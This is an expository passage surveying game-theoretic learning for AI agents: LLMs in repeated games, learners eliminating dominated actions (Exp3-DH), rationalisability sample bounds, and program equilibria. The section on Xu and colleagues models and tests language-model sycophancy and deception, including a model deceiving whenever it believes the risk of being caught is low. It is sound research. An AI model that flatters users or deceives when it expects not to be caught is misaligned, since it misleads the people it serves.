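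The looser requirement allows for the way language models choose, which involves some randomness. Kang models such an agent as picking one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each, and then best responding to that hypothesis alone. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the hypotheses have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, this costs the agent at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

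compared with a best response to its full belief. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18, and one that is 99% sure loses at most 0.02. The loss disappears as the agent makes up its mind.

To get round Nachbar's theorem, Kang uses Thomas Norman's (2022) result that agents need to predict only what happens along the path their own choices lead to, not what would happen after every conceivable history. This does not help in what Norman calls MM* games, so Kang excludes them, and these are the games in which being predictable does agents the most harm. In an MM* game, if any one agent had to commit to a single action and the others replied in their own interest, that agent would get less than the lowest payoff the others could force on it if it were free to respond to them. Matching pennies and rock, paper, scissors are MM* games, because anyone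 who commits to an action loses. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because an agent that commits to defecting gets 0, which is also the lowest payoff its opponent can force on it.

Kang also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's actual strategy, and that experience eventually rules out any hypothesis that would lead the agent to respond differently than it would to that strategy. This comes close to assuming that the agents can learn to predict one another. The opponent is an agent of the same kind, so its actual strategy is to form beliefs, pick a hypothesis at random and respond to it. The hypotheses in Kang's simulations are fixed deterministic rules. Such a rule may describe the opponent's moves perfectly once the two agents have settled into a pattern, but it is not the opponent's strategy. Reflective oracles are designed to let the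 set of hypotheses include that strategy.

Kang ran simulations in which two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a promotion game between two sellers, and a market in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The model chose its actions in one of three ways: answering directly with its reasoning switched off, predicting the opponent's next move and responding to it, or picking a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and simulating several plans against it. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the agents' actions fitted the target, with the range across the five games.

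| Target | Direct answer | Predict next move | Pick a hypothesis and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in the product-quality game, 100% in the rest | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative plan, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A particular cooperative plan, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

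In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that looks only one move ahead defects even when it predicts that its opponent will cooperate, because defecting earns 5 that round instead of 3. An agent has a reason to cooperate only if it considers how the opponent will react later. Kang proves that, under similar assumptions, looking one move ahead is enough to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, and the first row of the table is consistent with this result.

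The high scores in the last column are less impressive because the model had help. The prompt described the cooperative plan and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. A separate procedure, which Kang built around the model, simulated the candidate plans and selected the best. The experiment therefore tested whether a model with a planner can stick to an agreement that somebody else proposed, but not whether the model would find one by itself. Without the planner, the same model with the same information never followed the plan when payoffs were known.

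Nobody has shown that a language model, unaided, meets both of the theorem's conditions, Bayesian updating and best responding. Kang cites research suggesting that language models behave approximately like Bayesian learners when they adapt to examples in a prompt, but much of that work concerns tasks that stay the same, whereas a learning opponent changes its behaviour. The evidence on best responses is less favourable. Kang cites experiments in which models' decisions did not fit the probabilities they stated. In the tests described earlier, Llama 2 failed to act on its correct forecasts, while GPT-5.4 had trouble forming correct forecasts. These results do not refute the theorem, because the experiments are short and the theorem is about the long run, with no limit on how long that may be.

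### When the truth is missing from the prior

An agent can still learn without a grain of truth. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false comes to favour those that fit the data best. In a game the data depend on what the agent does, so a false belief can lead to actions that produce evidence for that belief. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built a theory of such situations, and Xu and colleagues apply it to language models.

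Let $Q(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true distribution of consequences after action $a$, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)$ be what the agent's model predicts when its parameter is $\theta$. If the agent takes action $a$ with frequency $\pi(a)$, it ends up believing in the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly a model fits the true distribution. An action is Berk–Nash rationalisable if it belongs to a set in which every action is a best response to some belief of this kind, learned from data that actions in the same set produce. As with ordinary rationalisability, one can find these actions by iterated elimination, here of actions that no learnable belief supports. Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Bayesian learner whose actions become optimal given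 its beliefs can settle only on actions that survive. An action that justifies itself without help from any other is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Xu and colleagues use this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent either agrees or corrects the user, and then the user approves or disapproves. They assume that the agent sees agreement and honesty as opposites on a single scale: if it thinks agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, it thinks honesty does so with probability $1 - \theta$. In reality the two rates are separate numbers, $p_S$ for agreement and $p_H$ for honesty. An agent that agrees with frequency $\pi$ will learn

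$$\theta = \pi\, p_S + (1 - \pi)(1 - p_H)$$

and will prefer to agree if this is above 1/2.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees infers that $\theta$ is 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest infers that $\theta$ is 0.2 and stays honest. Each agent's belief fits everything it sees, although honesty wins approval 20 percentage points more often.

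| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Agrees |
| 30% | 80% | Is honest |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on how it starts |
| 20% | 40% | Can settle on neither |

In the last row, each action does badly enough that an agent taking it concludes the other must be good. An agent that could estimate the two rates separately would be honest in every row but the first. Raising the approval of honesty from 80% to 95% in the third row would not remove the sycophantic equilibrium, because an agent that always agrees would never observe the change. The equilibrium would disappear only if the approval of agreement fell below 50%.

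In their model of deception, the agent gets 10 for being honest, 100 for deceiving successfully and −100 if caught, so deception is the better choice only if the risk of being caught is below 45%. The agent's behaviour depends on the range of risks it can imagine. If it cannot believe in a risk above 10%, it expects at least 80 from deceiving and keeps doing so even if it is caught nine times out of ten. If it cannot believe in a risk below 90%, it is always honest. An agent that can imagine anything from 10% to 60% may be honest for a long time, but it learns nothing about the risk while it is honest, so it can come to believe the risk is low, try deception, get caught and stop.

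Xu and colleagues tested both theoretical models on six language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the sycophancy test, they varied how often users approved of agreement and of honesty, and ran each language model for 50 rounds, showing it its last ten results. The outcomes broadly followed the theory. The language models were reliably honest only when users mostly approved of honesty and mostly disapproved of agreement, and they switched between the two most often when users disapproved of both. But a model that repeats an answer after approval and changes it after disapproval would also switch most in that case, so the pattern is weak evidence that the language models treat agreement and honesty as a single scale.

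In the deception test, a system prompt told the model what range of risks to believe in. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, and models with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe and not rely only on rewards and penalties. But a model that was just following its instructions would produce the same results, so the test does not establish that ordinary models have such rigid beliefs. The theory also assumes a fixed environment, so it does not cover opponents who notice an agent's mistaken belief and change their behaviour to exploit it.

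## Proofs and simulations on how fast learners drop dominated actions

The Bayesian agents of the previous section form beliefs about one another's strategies. Many learning algorithms are simpler: they keep a score of how well each action has paid, and choose the higher-scoring actions more often. They need no model of the other agents, and they can work with bandit feedback, where an agent sees only the payoff, often noisy, of the action it took. Researchers usually judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned over $T$ rounds by always playing the best single action:

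$$R_n(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_n(a, a_{-n}(t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_n(a_n(t), a_{-n}(t)).$$

A no-regret algorithm's average regret falls to zero or below as $T$ grows. If every agent runs one, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

### Dominated actions without regret

In the earlier example of two drivers, a coarse correlated equilibrium used a dominated action one time in ten. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions. Suppose the drivers still earn 1 in a round if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, but instead of the fine, each can burn 0.2 for no benefit. Whichever side a driver chooses, keeping the money dominates burning it. Suppose also that both drive on the left in odd rounds and on the right in even rounds, and both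 burn 0.2 every time. Each earns 0.8 per round. A driver who always kept to one side and burned nothing would have earned 0.5 per round on average, because the other driver is on that side only half the time. So neither driver has any regret, even though both play a dominated action in every round.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, proved that this can happen even when regret falls at the fastest possible rate. Their examples include simple models of traffic congestion, where a theorem limits how far total payoffs in a coarse correlated equilibrium can fall below the best possible, which gave theorists good reason to trust these equilibria. An algorithm could, for instance, follow the drivers' script while its payoffs match the script, and switch to a standard no-regret method once they don't. Piliouras and colleagues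 chose their algorithms to produce the bad outcome, so ordinary algorithms may behave differently. In 2017 Johanne Cohen, Amélie Héliou and Panayotis Mertikopoulos showed that exponential weights, one of the best-known no-regret algorithms, drops dominated actions exponentially fast if it has access to the payoff of every action.

Swap regret is a stricter measure, which compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played it, such as keeping the money whenever it drove left and burned some. The drivers would gain 0.2 per round from such replacements, so an algorithm without swap regret could not keep playing this way. If no agent has swap regret, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which every action is rationalisable. But after any finite number of rounds of play the equilibrium is only approximate,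 which matters a great deal when many rounds of elimination are needed.

### The diamond-in-the-rough game

Wu and colleagues designed a game called "diamond in the rough" to test whether learners can complete a long elimination of dominated actions. Agents A and B each pick a number from 1 to $K$. Each earns the number it picked, except that A gets $-c$ if its number exceeds B's by more than 1, and B gets $-c$ if its number exceeds A's. With $K = 3$, the payoffs to A and B are as follows.

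| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
| A plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| A plays 3 | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Elimination takes four rounds.

1. Whatever B does, A earns 2 by playing 2 and only 1 by playing 1, so A drops 1.
2. Playing 2 was risky for B only because A might play 1. It now always earns B 2, so B drops 1.
3. Playing 3 was risky for A only because B might play 1. It now always earns A 3, so A drops 2.
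4. A is certain to play 3, so B earns 3 by doing the same and drops 2.

Both agents end up playing 3, the best outcome for each. With $K$ numbers, the elimination length is $2K - 2$, and the only correlated equilibrium has both agents playing $K$. An agent that knows the payoffs can work this out before the first round, but a learner has to find it by playing. Since the actions could carry arbitrary labels, the learner cannot assume that higher numbers are better.

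In what follows, all payoffs are divided by the larger of $K$ and $c$, so that they lie between −1 and 1.

### An almost exact equilibrium that misses the exact one

In an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by replacing one recommended action with another. Wu and colleagues proved that if $c$ is above 1 and $\varepsilon$ is at least $c^{-(2K-2)}$, the diamond-in-the-rough game has an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium in which the agents never both play $K$. Their total payoff is then at most

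$$\frac{1 + \lceil \log(1/\varepsilon)/\log c \rceil}{2K}$$

of what they would get in the exact equilibrium. If $K$ and $c$ are both 10 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, this is one half. Their proof gives the following probabilities for that case.

| A plays | B plays | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1% |
| … | … | A tenth of the one before |
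| 1 | 1 | 0.000001% |

Before the division by 10, A could gain 1 by playing 6 when the signal recommends 5, if B plays 5. But B plays 4 about one time in ten, and A would then lose 15, so A prefers to follow the signal. B's occasional 4s make sense because A sometimes plays 4 too, and so on down the table. The only mistake is in the last row, where A plays 1 but could gain 0.1 by playing 2. This happens once in a hundred million rounds, so the average gain from correcting it is one billionth. That error is enough to keep both agents at 5 or below.

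The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that learners end up there. Low swap regret therefore doesn't guarantee that they avoid it. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best algorithm available to them would need about $10^{13}$ rounds to guarantee an accuracy of one in a billion. In their simulations, low-swap-regret learners were still stuck on the first few actions after $10^8$ rounds.

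Approximate Nash equilibria are much safer than approximate correlated equilibria. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) proved a bound in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that shows this for the same game. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an accuracy of two in a million keeps each agent's probability of playing an iteratively dominated action below 0.2%. Agents in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, so if A rarely plays 1, it does so rarely whatever B is doing, and B has no reason to play 1 either. In a correlated equilibrium, an action can be rare overall and still be likely when the other agent receives a particular recommendation. However, approximate Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, and in the worst case the number of samples needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of agents.

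### How old payoffs slow elimination down

The second barrier concerns what particular algorithms do. In dual averaging, each action has a score, which is the sum of its past payoffs, each multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_s$ in force at the time. The algorithm turns the scores into probabilities by solving

$$p_t = \arg\max_{x}\Big\{\sum_i x_i\, y_i(t) - h(x)\Big\}, \qquad y_i(t) = \sum_{s<t} \eta_s\, u_i(s),$$

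where $h$ is a convex function that usually discourages putting all the probability on one action. Different choices of $h$ give exponential weights, lazy gradient descent and fictitious play, in which an agent best responds to the others' average past behaviour.

In the version of the theorem in Wu's dissertation, both agents use dual averaging in the diamond-in-the-rough game. If $K$ is at least 3, $c$ is at least $3K^2$, and the learning rate never increases, then B plays $K$ with a probability of at most 1/2 in every round up to round $3^{K-2}$. That is 6,561 rounds for 10 actions, 387 million for 20, and about $8 \times 10^{22}$ for 50. The theorem holds even if each agent learns the exact expected payoff of all its actions after every round, so noise does not explain the slow learning.

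The delay comes from losses that high actions suffered early on. Suppose that for the first $T$ rounds B puts at least $1/K$ of its probability on the lowest $n$ actions. A's actions from $n+2$ upwards then lose more than $2/(3K)$ per round on average, because of the penalty for getting too far ahead. Even if B then changes completely, these actions can earn at most $K/c$ per round. Making up the loss therefore takes at least

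$$\frac{2/(3K)}{K/c} = \frac{2c}{3K^2}$$

times as long as it took to build up, which is twice as long if $c = 3K^2$. Meanwhile A's action 1 has never lost anything, so A keeps putting weight on its low actions, and B's high actions build up losses in turn. By the time the agents can move up one action, the total time has at least tripled, and they have to do this about $K$ times.

This explains how exponential weights can drop actions that are dominated from the start exponentially fast and still be exponentially slow here. An action that becomes dominated later has a good record from when it was sensible, and the longer the agents have been playing, the longer it takes to outweigh that record.

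Wu extends the theorem to all "merit-based" algorithms, which never give a lower-scoring action a higher probability than a higher-scoring one. These include follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The condition on $c$ makes the penalty for overreaching very large compared with the reward for moving up, but the simulations below show similar delays with much smaller penalties. Wu leaves open whether online mirror descent, a related family of algorithms, always has the same problem.

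### Exp3-DH

If old payoffs cause the delay, a natural remedy is to give them less weight. Wu and colleagues do this in Exp3-DH (for "diminishing history"), which modifies Exp3, a standard version of exponential weights for bandit feedback. Each agent starts with a score $y_i = 0$ for each of its $K$ actions and repeats the following steps.

1. It gives action $i$ the probability
$$p_i(t) = (1-\epsilon_t)\frac{e^{y_i(t)}}{\sum_j e^{y_j(t)}} + \frac{\epsilon_t}{K}, \qquad \epsilon_t = t^{-b}.$$
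The second term makes the agent keep trying every action. If $b = 1/3$, it picks an action at random in 10% of cases by round 1,000 and 1% by round 1,000,000.
2. It draws an action and observes that action's noisy payoff.
3. It divides the payoff by the probability of the action it took, and records an estimate $\tilde u_i(t)$ of zero for the others. An action that it plays 10% of the time therefore counts ten times as much when it does come up, which makes the estimates right on average.
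4. It discounts all the old scores and adds the new estimates:
$$y_i(t+1) = \Big(\frac{t-1}{t}\Big)^{\beta} y_i(t) + \tilde u_i(t).$$

Many bandit algorithms deliberately underestimate payoffs in step 3, which helps a single learner. Wu and colleagues avoid this because it could hide the advantage of a dominating action.

The discount in step 4 gives a payoff from round $\tau$ the weight $(\tau/t)^\beta$ in round $t$. If $\beta = 20$, a payoff from halfway through the history counts for about a millionth of a new one, while a payoff from 95% of the way through counts for 36%. The algorithm thus relies on roughly the latest twentieth of its history. That twentieth contains more rounds as play goes on, so the noise averages out, which would not happen if the algorithm used only the last hundred rounds.

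Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which a strategy beats an action that it eliminates. In Wu's proof, once the agents have dropped one set of actions, the total number of rounds has to grow by a factor of about

$$\Big(1 + \frac{16}{\Delta}\Big)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

before they drop the next set, if play has gone on long enough for noise not to be the limiting factor. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 18$, this factor is 1.31, so eighteen rounds of elimination multiply the time by about 120. Without discounting, the same formula gives a factor of 161 for every single round of elimination.

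Wu and colleagues prove that if all $N$ agents run Exp3-DH with $b = 1/3$ and a large enough $\beta$, then with high probability they bring every iteratively dominated action down to a probability of at most $\varepsilon/(4KN)$ within

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{\beta^{3/2}\,(1+\sigma^3)\,M}{m^3}\Big)$$

rounds. Here $M$ is the larger of $N^3$ and $K^{3/2}$, $m$ is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$, $\sigma$ measures the noise, and the notation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in every quantity, although halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ can still mean eight times as many rounds. A good value of $\beta$ is around the elimination length. An agent that doesn't know the elimination length can use the total number of actions in the game, which is always larger.

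The guarantee covers the agents' current behaviour, whereas regret results usually cover only their average behaviour over the whole history. Piliouras and colleagues, for example, constructed games between six agents in which average play approaches a correlated equilibrium as fast as possible while the agents' actual behaviour stays chaotic.

### Learning without reasoning about incentives

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that an agent that observes only its own reward can discover the first round of elimination from data, but can't discover the second without reasoning about the other agent's incentives. Exp3-DH is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Once B has stopped playing 1, A can learn from its own payoffs that 3 is better than 2, without knowing why B stopped. The claim does hold when the other agent keeps playing its dominated actions, because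 the evidence for the second round then never appears.

For the same reason, the theorem about Exp3-DH requires every agent to run it. If B learns slowly and still plays 1 most of the time, A does badly by playing 3, even though 3 would be rational against a rational opponent. An incentive-aware agent that worked out the solution in advance would lose by playing it from the start. To do well, it would also have to predict how quickly B learns.

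Wu tested Exp3-DH against agents that don't cooperate in this way. In one test, the opponent in a ten-action diamond-in-the-rough game switched to a randomly chosen action every 1,000 rounds. In another, a single agent chose among options whose rewards changed every 1,000 rounds. In both tests, Exp3-DH's regret was about the same as Exp3's or lower. But Wu could also construct cases in which its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is not a no-regret algorithm. Exp3-DH eliminates dominated actions quickly in self-play, but it lacks Exp3's guarantee of low regret against any opponent. Exp3 can be very slow to eliminate these actions. Whether one algorithm can combine fast elimination in self-play with that guarantee is an open question.

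### Simulations of the game and the used-car market

Wu and colleagues compared Exp3-DH with five other algorithms in self-play: Exp3, two variants with stronger regret guarantees, one designed for low swap regret, and one whose learning rate increases over time. They measured how far through the elimination an agent's typical action would survive, on a scale where 1 means only rationalisable actions remain.

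In a game with 10 actions and $c = 20$, Exp3-DH made clearly more progress than the other five algorithms over a million rounds. Its lead was greater with 20 actions and $c = 40$. After 100 million rounds of that game, the other algorithms had completed only five or six of the 38 rounds of elimination. The theorem about slow learning would require $c$ to be at least 1,200 here, so learning can be slow even when $c$ is far below the theorem's threshold. Among the other five, the algorithm with an increasing learning rate did comparatively well, which fits the explanation that old payoffs slow learning.

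In a less artificial test, Wu and colleagues simulated a used-car market with one buyer and 50 or 200 sellers. Listing a car cost 3, each car was 1 better in quality than the next, and sellers judged their own cars with some error. Without this error, about three sellers would have left at a time, and elimination would have taken at least 33 rounds with 50 sellers and 133 with 200. The market collapsed much faster when everyone used Exp3-DH than when everyone used one of the other algorithms.

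In this market, faster learning makes the gains from trade disappear sooner, whereas in the diamond-in-the-rough game it makes both agents better off. Eliminating dominated actions can also help customers at the expense of sellers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses elimination to limit the prices that can survive when competing sellers learn.

The designers of Exp3-DH ran all these simulations and chose its parameters to suit each game. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in the 20-action game, but a seller in a real market would not know the elimination length when choosing parameters.

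### Finding a rationalisable action is easier than checking one

Wang and colleagues count an action as dominated only if some strategy beats it by at least $\Delta$, since nobody can detect arbitrarily small differences from noisy payoffs. They found that any method can need at least on the order of $K^{N-1}/\Delta^2$ samples, or plays of the game, to decide whether a given action is rationalisable. This number grows exponentially with the number of agents, $N$.

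The proof compares two games. In the first, the last agent earns 0 from action 1 and $\Delta$ from any other action, so action 1 is dominated. The second is the same except that action 1 earns $2\Delta$ against one secret combination of the others' actions, which makes it rationalisable. The only way to tell the games apart is to try every combination often enough to average out the noise.

Finding one rationalisable action for each agent is much cheaper. Wang and colleagues use iterated best response, which starts from any combination of actions. In each round, every agent in turn tries all its actions while the others hold theirs fixed, and notes which pays best. All the agents then switch to these best responses together. In the three-action game above, starting with both agents playing 1, the method gives:

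| Round | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

The method works because elimination cannot remove an action while it is a best response to actions still in the game. If the agents' current actions survive one round of elimination, their best responses survive at least two, and the best responses to those survive at least three. After $L$ rounds of best responses, where $L$ is the elimination length, the agents' actions survive every round of elimination. The method needs about $LNK/\Delta^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

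The two results are compatible because finding a rationalisable combination of actions requires different evidence from deciding whether a single action is rationalisable. One belief that supports an action is enough to justify it, and iterated best response builds a chain of such beliefs. Rejecting an action requires ruling out every belief that might support it, and with many agents there are too many to check. Suppose each agent has ten actions, $\Delta$ is 0.05, and we want to be right 90% of the time. With ten agents, deciding whether a single action is rationalisable can take at least 40 billion samples, while 660 million are enough to find a rationalisable combination, even with the longest possible elimination. With twenty agents, the numbers are $4 \times 10^{20}$ and 2.9 billion.

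Wang and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about $NK/\Delta^2$ samples, even in games that need at most two rounds of elimination. Their method is therefore close to the best possible when elimination takes few rounds. They conjecture that the extra factor of $L$ is unavoidable in longer games.

### Equilibria that use only rationalisable actions

A rationalisable combination need not be an equilibrium, since each agent may be responding to something the others no longer do. Wang and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms for finding approximate equilibria that use only rationalisable actions. Eliminating all other actions first would take too long, because it would require checking every action. Their method instead starts from one combination found by iterated best response and then runs exponential weights. As long as the others stick almost entirely to rationalisable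 actions, any other action loses at least about $\Delta/2$ per round compared with some alternative, so its probability stays very small. The algorithm uses a high learning rate and repeated samples in the early rounds, when noise could otherwise hide this loss, and at the end it deletes all actions with very small probabilities.

| Goal | Samples needed, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| One rationalisable combination | $LNK/\Delta^2$ |
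| Rationalisable $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium | $LNK/\Delta^2 + NK/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Rationalisable $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium | $LNK/\Delta^2 + NK^2/\min\{\varepsilon^2, \Delta^2\}$ |

Learning an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium takes only about $K/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Part of the increase in samples needed for rationalisability is a factor of $N$, which arises because only one agent experiments at a time.

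Wang and colleagues also describe a method that works with any equilibrium-finding algorithm. It finds an equilibrium among a few actions known to be rationalisable, checks whether any agent has a better response outside that set, adds that response if there is one, and repeats. Every action it adds is rationalisable because it is a best response to rationalisable play.

For finding one rationalisable combination, iterated best response has a better bound than Exp3-DH because its bound grows more slowly with the number of agents, the number of actions, the elimination length and $1/\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is ten times smaller, iterated best response needs about 100 times as many samples, while the bound for Exp3-DH grows a thousandfold. Wu objects that the comparison is unfair because iterated best response makes agents coordinate, since all the others must keep their actions fixed while one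 tries its own. Wang and colleagues point out that the agents can agree on a schedule before the game and need not communicate afterwards.

How much this matters depends on who controls the agents. A developer who trains several agents in a simulator can make them take turns, and has little reason to use the slower method. Rival used-car dealers have no reason to keep their prices fixed while a competitor experiments. Exp3-DH requires less of them, but they would still all have to adopt the same type of algorithm, including those who could do better by exploiting the others' short memory. Wu leaves open how fast agents could eliminate dominated actions without any coordination, and how much communication they would need to go faster.

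## Theoretical results on what rationalisable play leads to

Dropping dominated actions quickly is useful only if the remaining actions are worth taking. In the diamond-in-the-rough game, elimination leads both agents to their best outcome, but in the used-car market it ends all trade. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a more worrying example, in which two agents agree almost completely about what is good but rationalisable play produces the worst possible result.

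### Two agents that almost agree

Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and its users care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own choice is lower and 2 if the choices are equal. The game is a form of the Traveller's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. The table gives an agent's payoff for some of its choices against each choice by the other agent.

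| Agent's choice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 with probability 80%, 3 with 10%, 0 with 10% | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that expects the other to choose 7 does better with 6, which gives it 10. Choosing 6 does not quite dominate choosing 7, because the two give the same payoff when the other agent chooses 5 or less. Removing 7 therefore requires a randomised strategy, such as the one in the last row, which has a higher payoff than 7 in every column. Once both agents have dropped 7, the same mixture with 5 in place of 6 dominates 6. Each round removes the highest quality that is left. The seventh and last round removes 1, and is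 the only round that needs no randomising, because 0 gives a higher payoff than 1 against both remaining choices. Both agents end up choosing 0 and get 2 each.

A wider scale would bring the agents' goals even closer together, but it would not help them. If qualities ran from 0 to 100 with the same bonus, both agents could get 102 by choosing 100, but a hundred rounds of elimination would still lead them to 0. Neither giving each agent almost exactly the goals that people want nor making the agents more competent therefore guarantees that several of them will do well together. Caspar Oesterheld said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent can be very good at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium.

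No-regret learning does not always converge to 0, although Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, including no-regret ones, would. Suppose the agents always match each other's quality and use all eight qualities equally often. Each then averages a payoff of 5.5, while the best fixed choice would average 4.5, so neither has any regret. Agents without swap regret do end up at 0 in the long run, and agents that all run Exp3-DH get there fast, so slow learners would be better for everyone here.

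The argument for 0 assumes that the agents meet once, cannot make binding commitments, cannot see how the other decides, and choose independently. Better outcomes become possible when any one of these assumptions is false.

### Repetition, commitments and payments

If the agents play the quality game repeatedly, each can choose 7 until the other chooses something lower, and 0 forever after that. An agent that undercuts then gains 1 in the current round but loses 7 in every later one. Continuing to choose 7 is therefore at least as good for an agent that values each round at least an eighth as much as the one before. But some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also creates a great many other equilibria, and agents that aim for different ones may reach none of them. Cooperation of this kind can also be brittle. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite simulations of players on a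 social network in which all the players suddenly stopped cooperating as the game's parameters gradually changed.

Agents that meet only once can change the game beforehand by giving up some of their options. Suppose one agent verifiably gives up quality 0. In every Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, the other agent chooses 0 and gets 4, while the first gets nothing. The second agent has no reason to give up 0 as well, since both would then choose 1 and get 3 each. If the first agent instead gives up everything except 7, the other's best response is to choose 6, which gives the first agent 6 and the other 10. Both do better than the 2 each would get without a commitment, although each would prefer the other to make it.

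In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing by committing to cooperate on its own. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. An agent that can only cooperate therefore ends up with 0, because the other does better by defecting. Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer proved that agents can always reach cooperation by taking turns to give up strategies, if they can give up mixed strategies as well as pure ones, for instance by ruling out defecting more than 90% of the time. AI agents could do this by adding lines of code one at a time, but each must be able to verify the other's last step before taking its own.

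Payments can also change what is rational. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that binding promises to pay can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs above, suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 3. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets only 4 − 2 = 2. Against a defector, an agent gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the only rationalisable action. The agents still have to settle the size of the promises. If one promises only 1.1, the other still does best to cooperate, but the first gets 3.9 and the other gets 2.1.

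### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies commitments that depend on the other side's commitment. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the quality game, a player could submit the program "choose 7 if the other program is identical to this one, and 0 otherwise". If both submit it, each gets 9, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. The players are still individually rational, but they now choose programs instead of qualities.

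Tennenholtz proved that this works generally. Under the theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), players can reach any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, provided each player gets at least the minimum to which the others could hold it. In the quality game that minimum is 2, so the best outcome, the worst, and everything in between are all possible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate. If their default choices would give a poor result, they switch to one that is at least as good for both.

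Such a change is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no player worse off however the original game would have gone. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises that anyone watching the game could see being broken. Proofs in this area typically assume that players eliminate dominated actions. Rationalisability then helps because it lets the players predict how a modified game will go.

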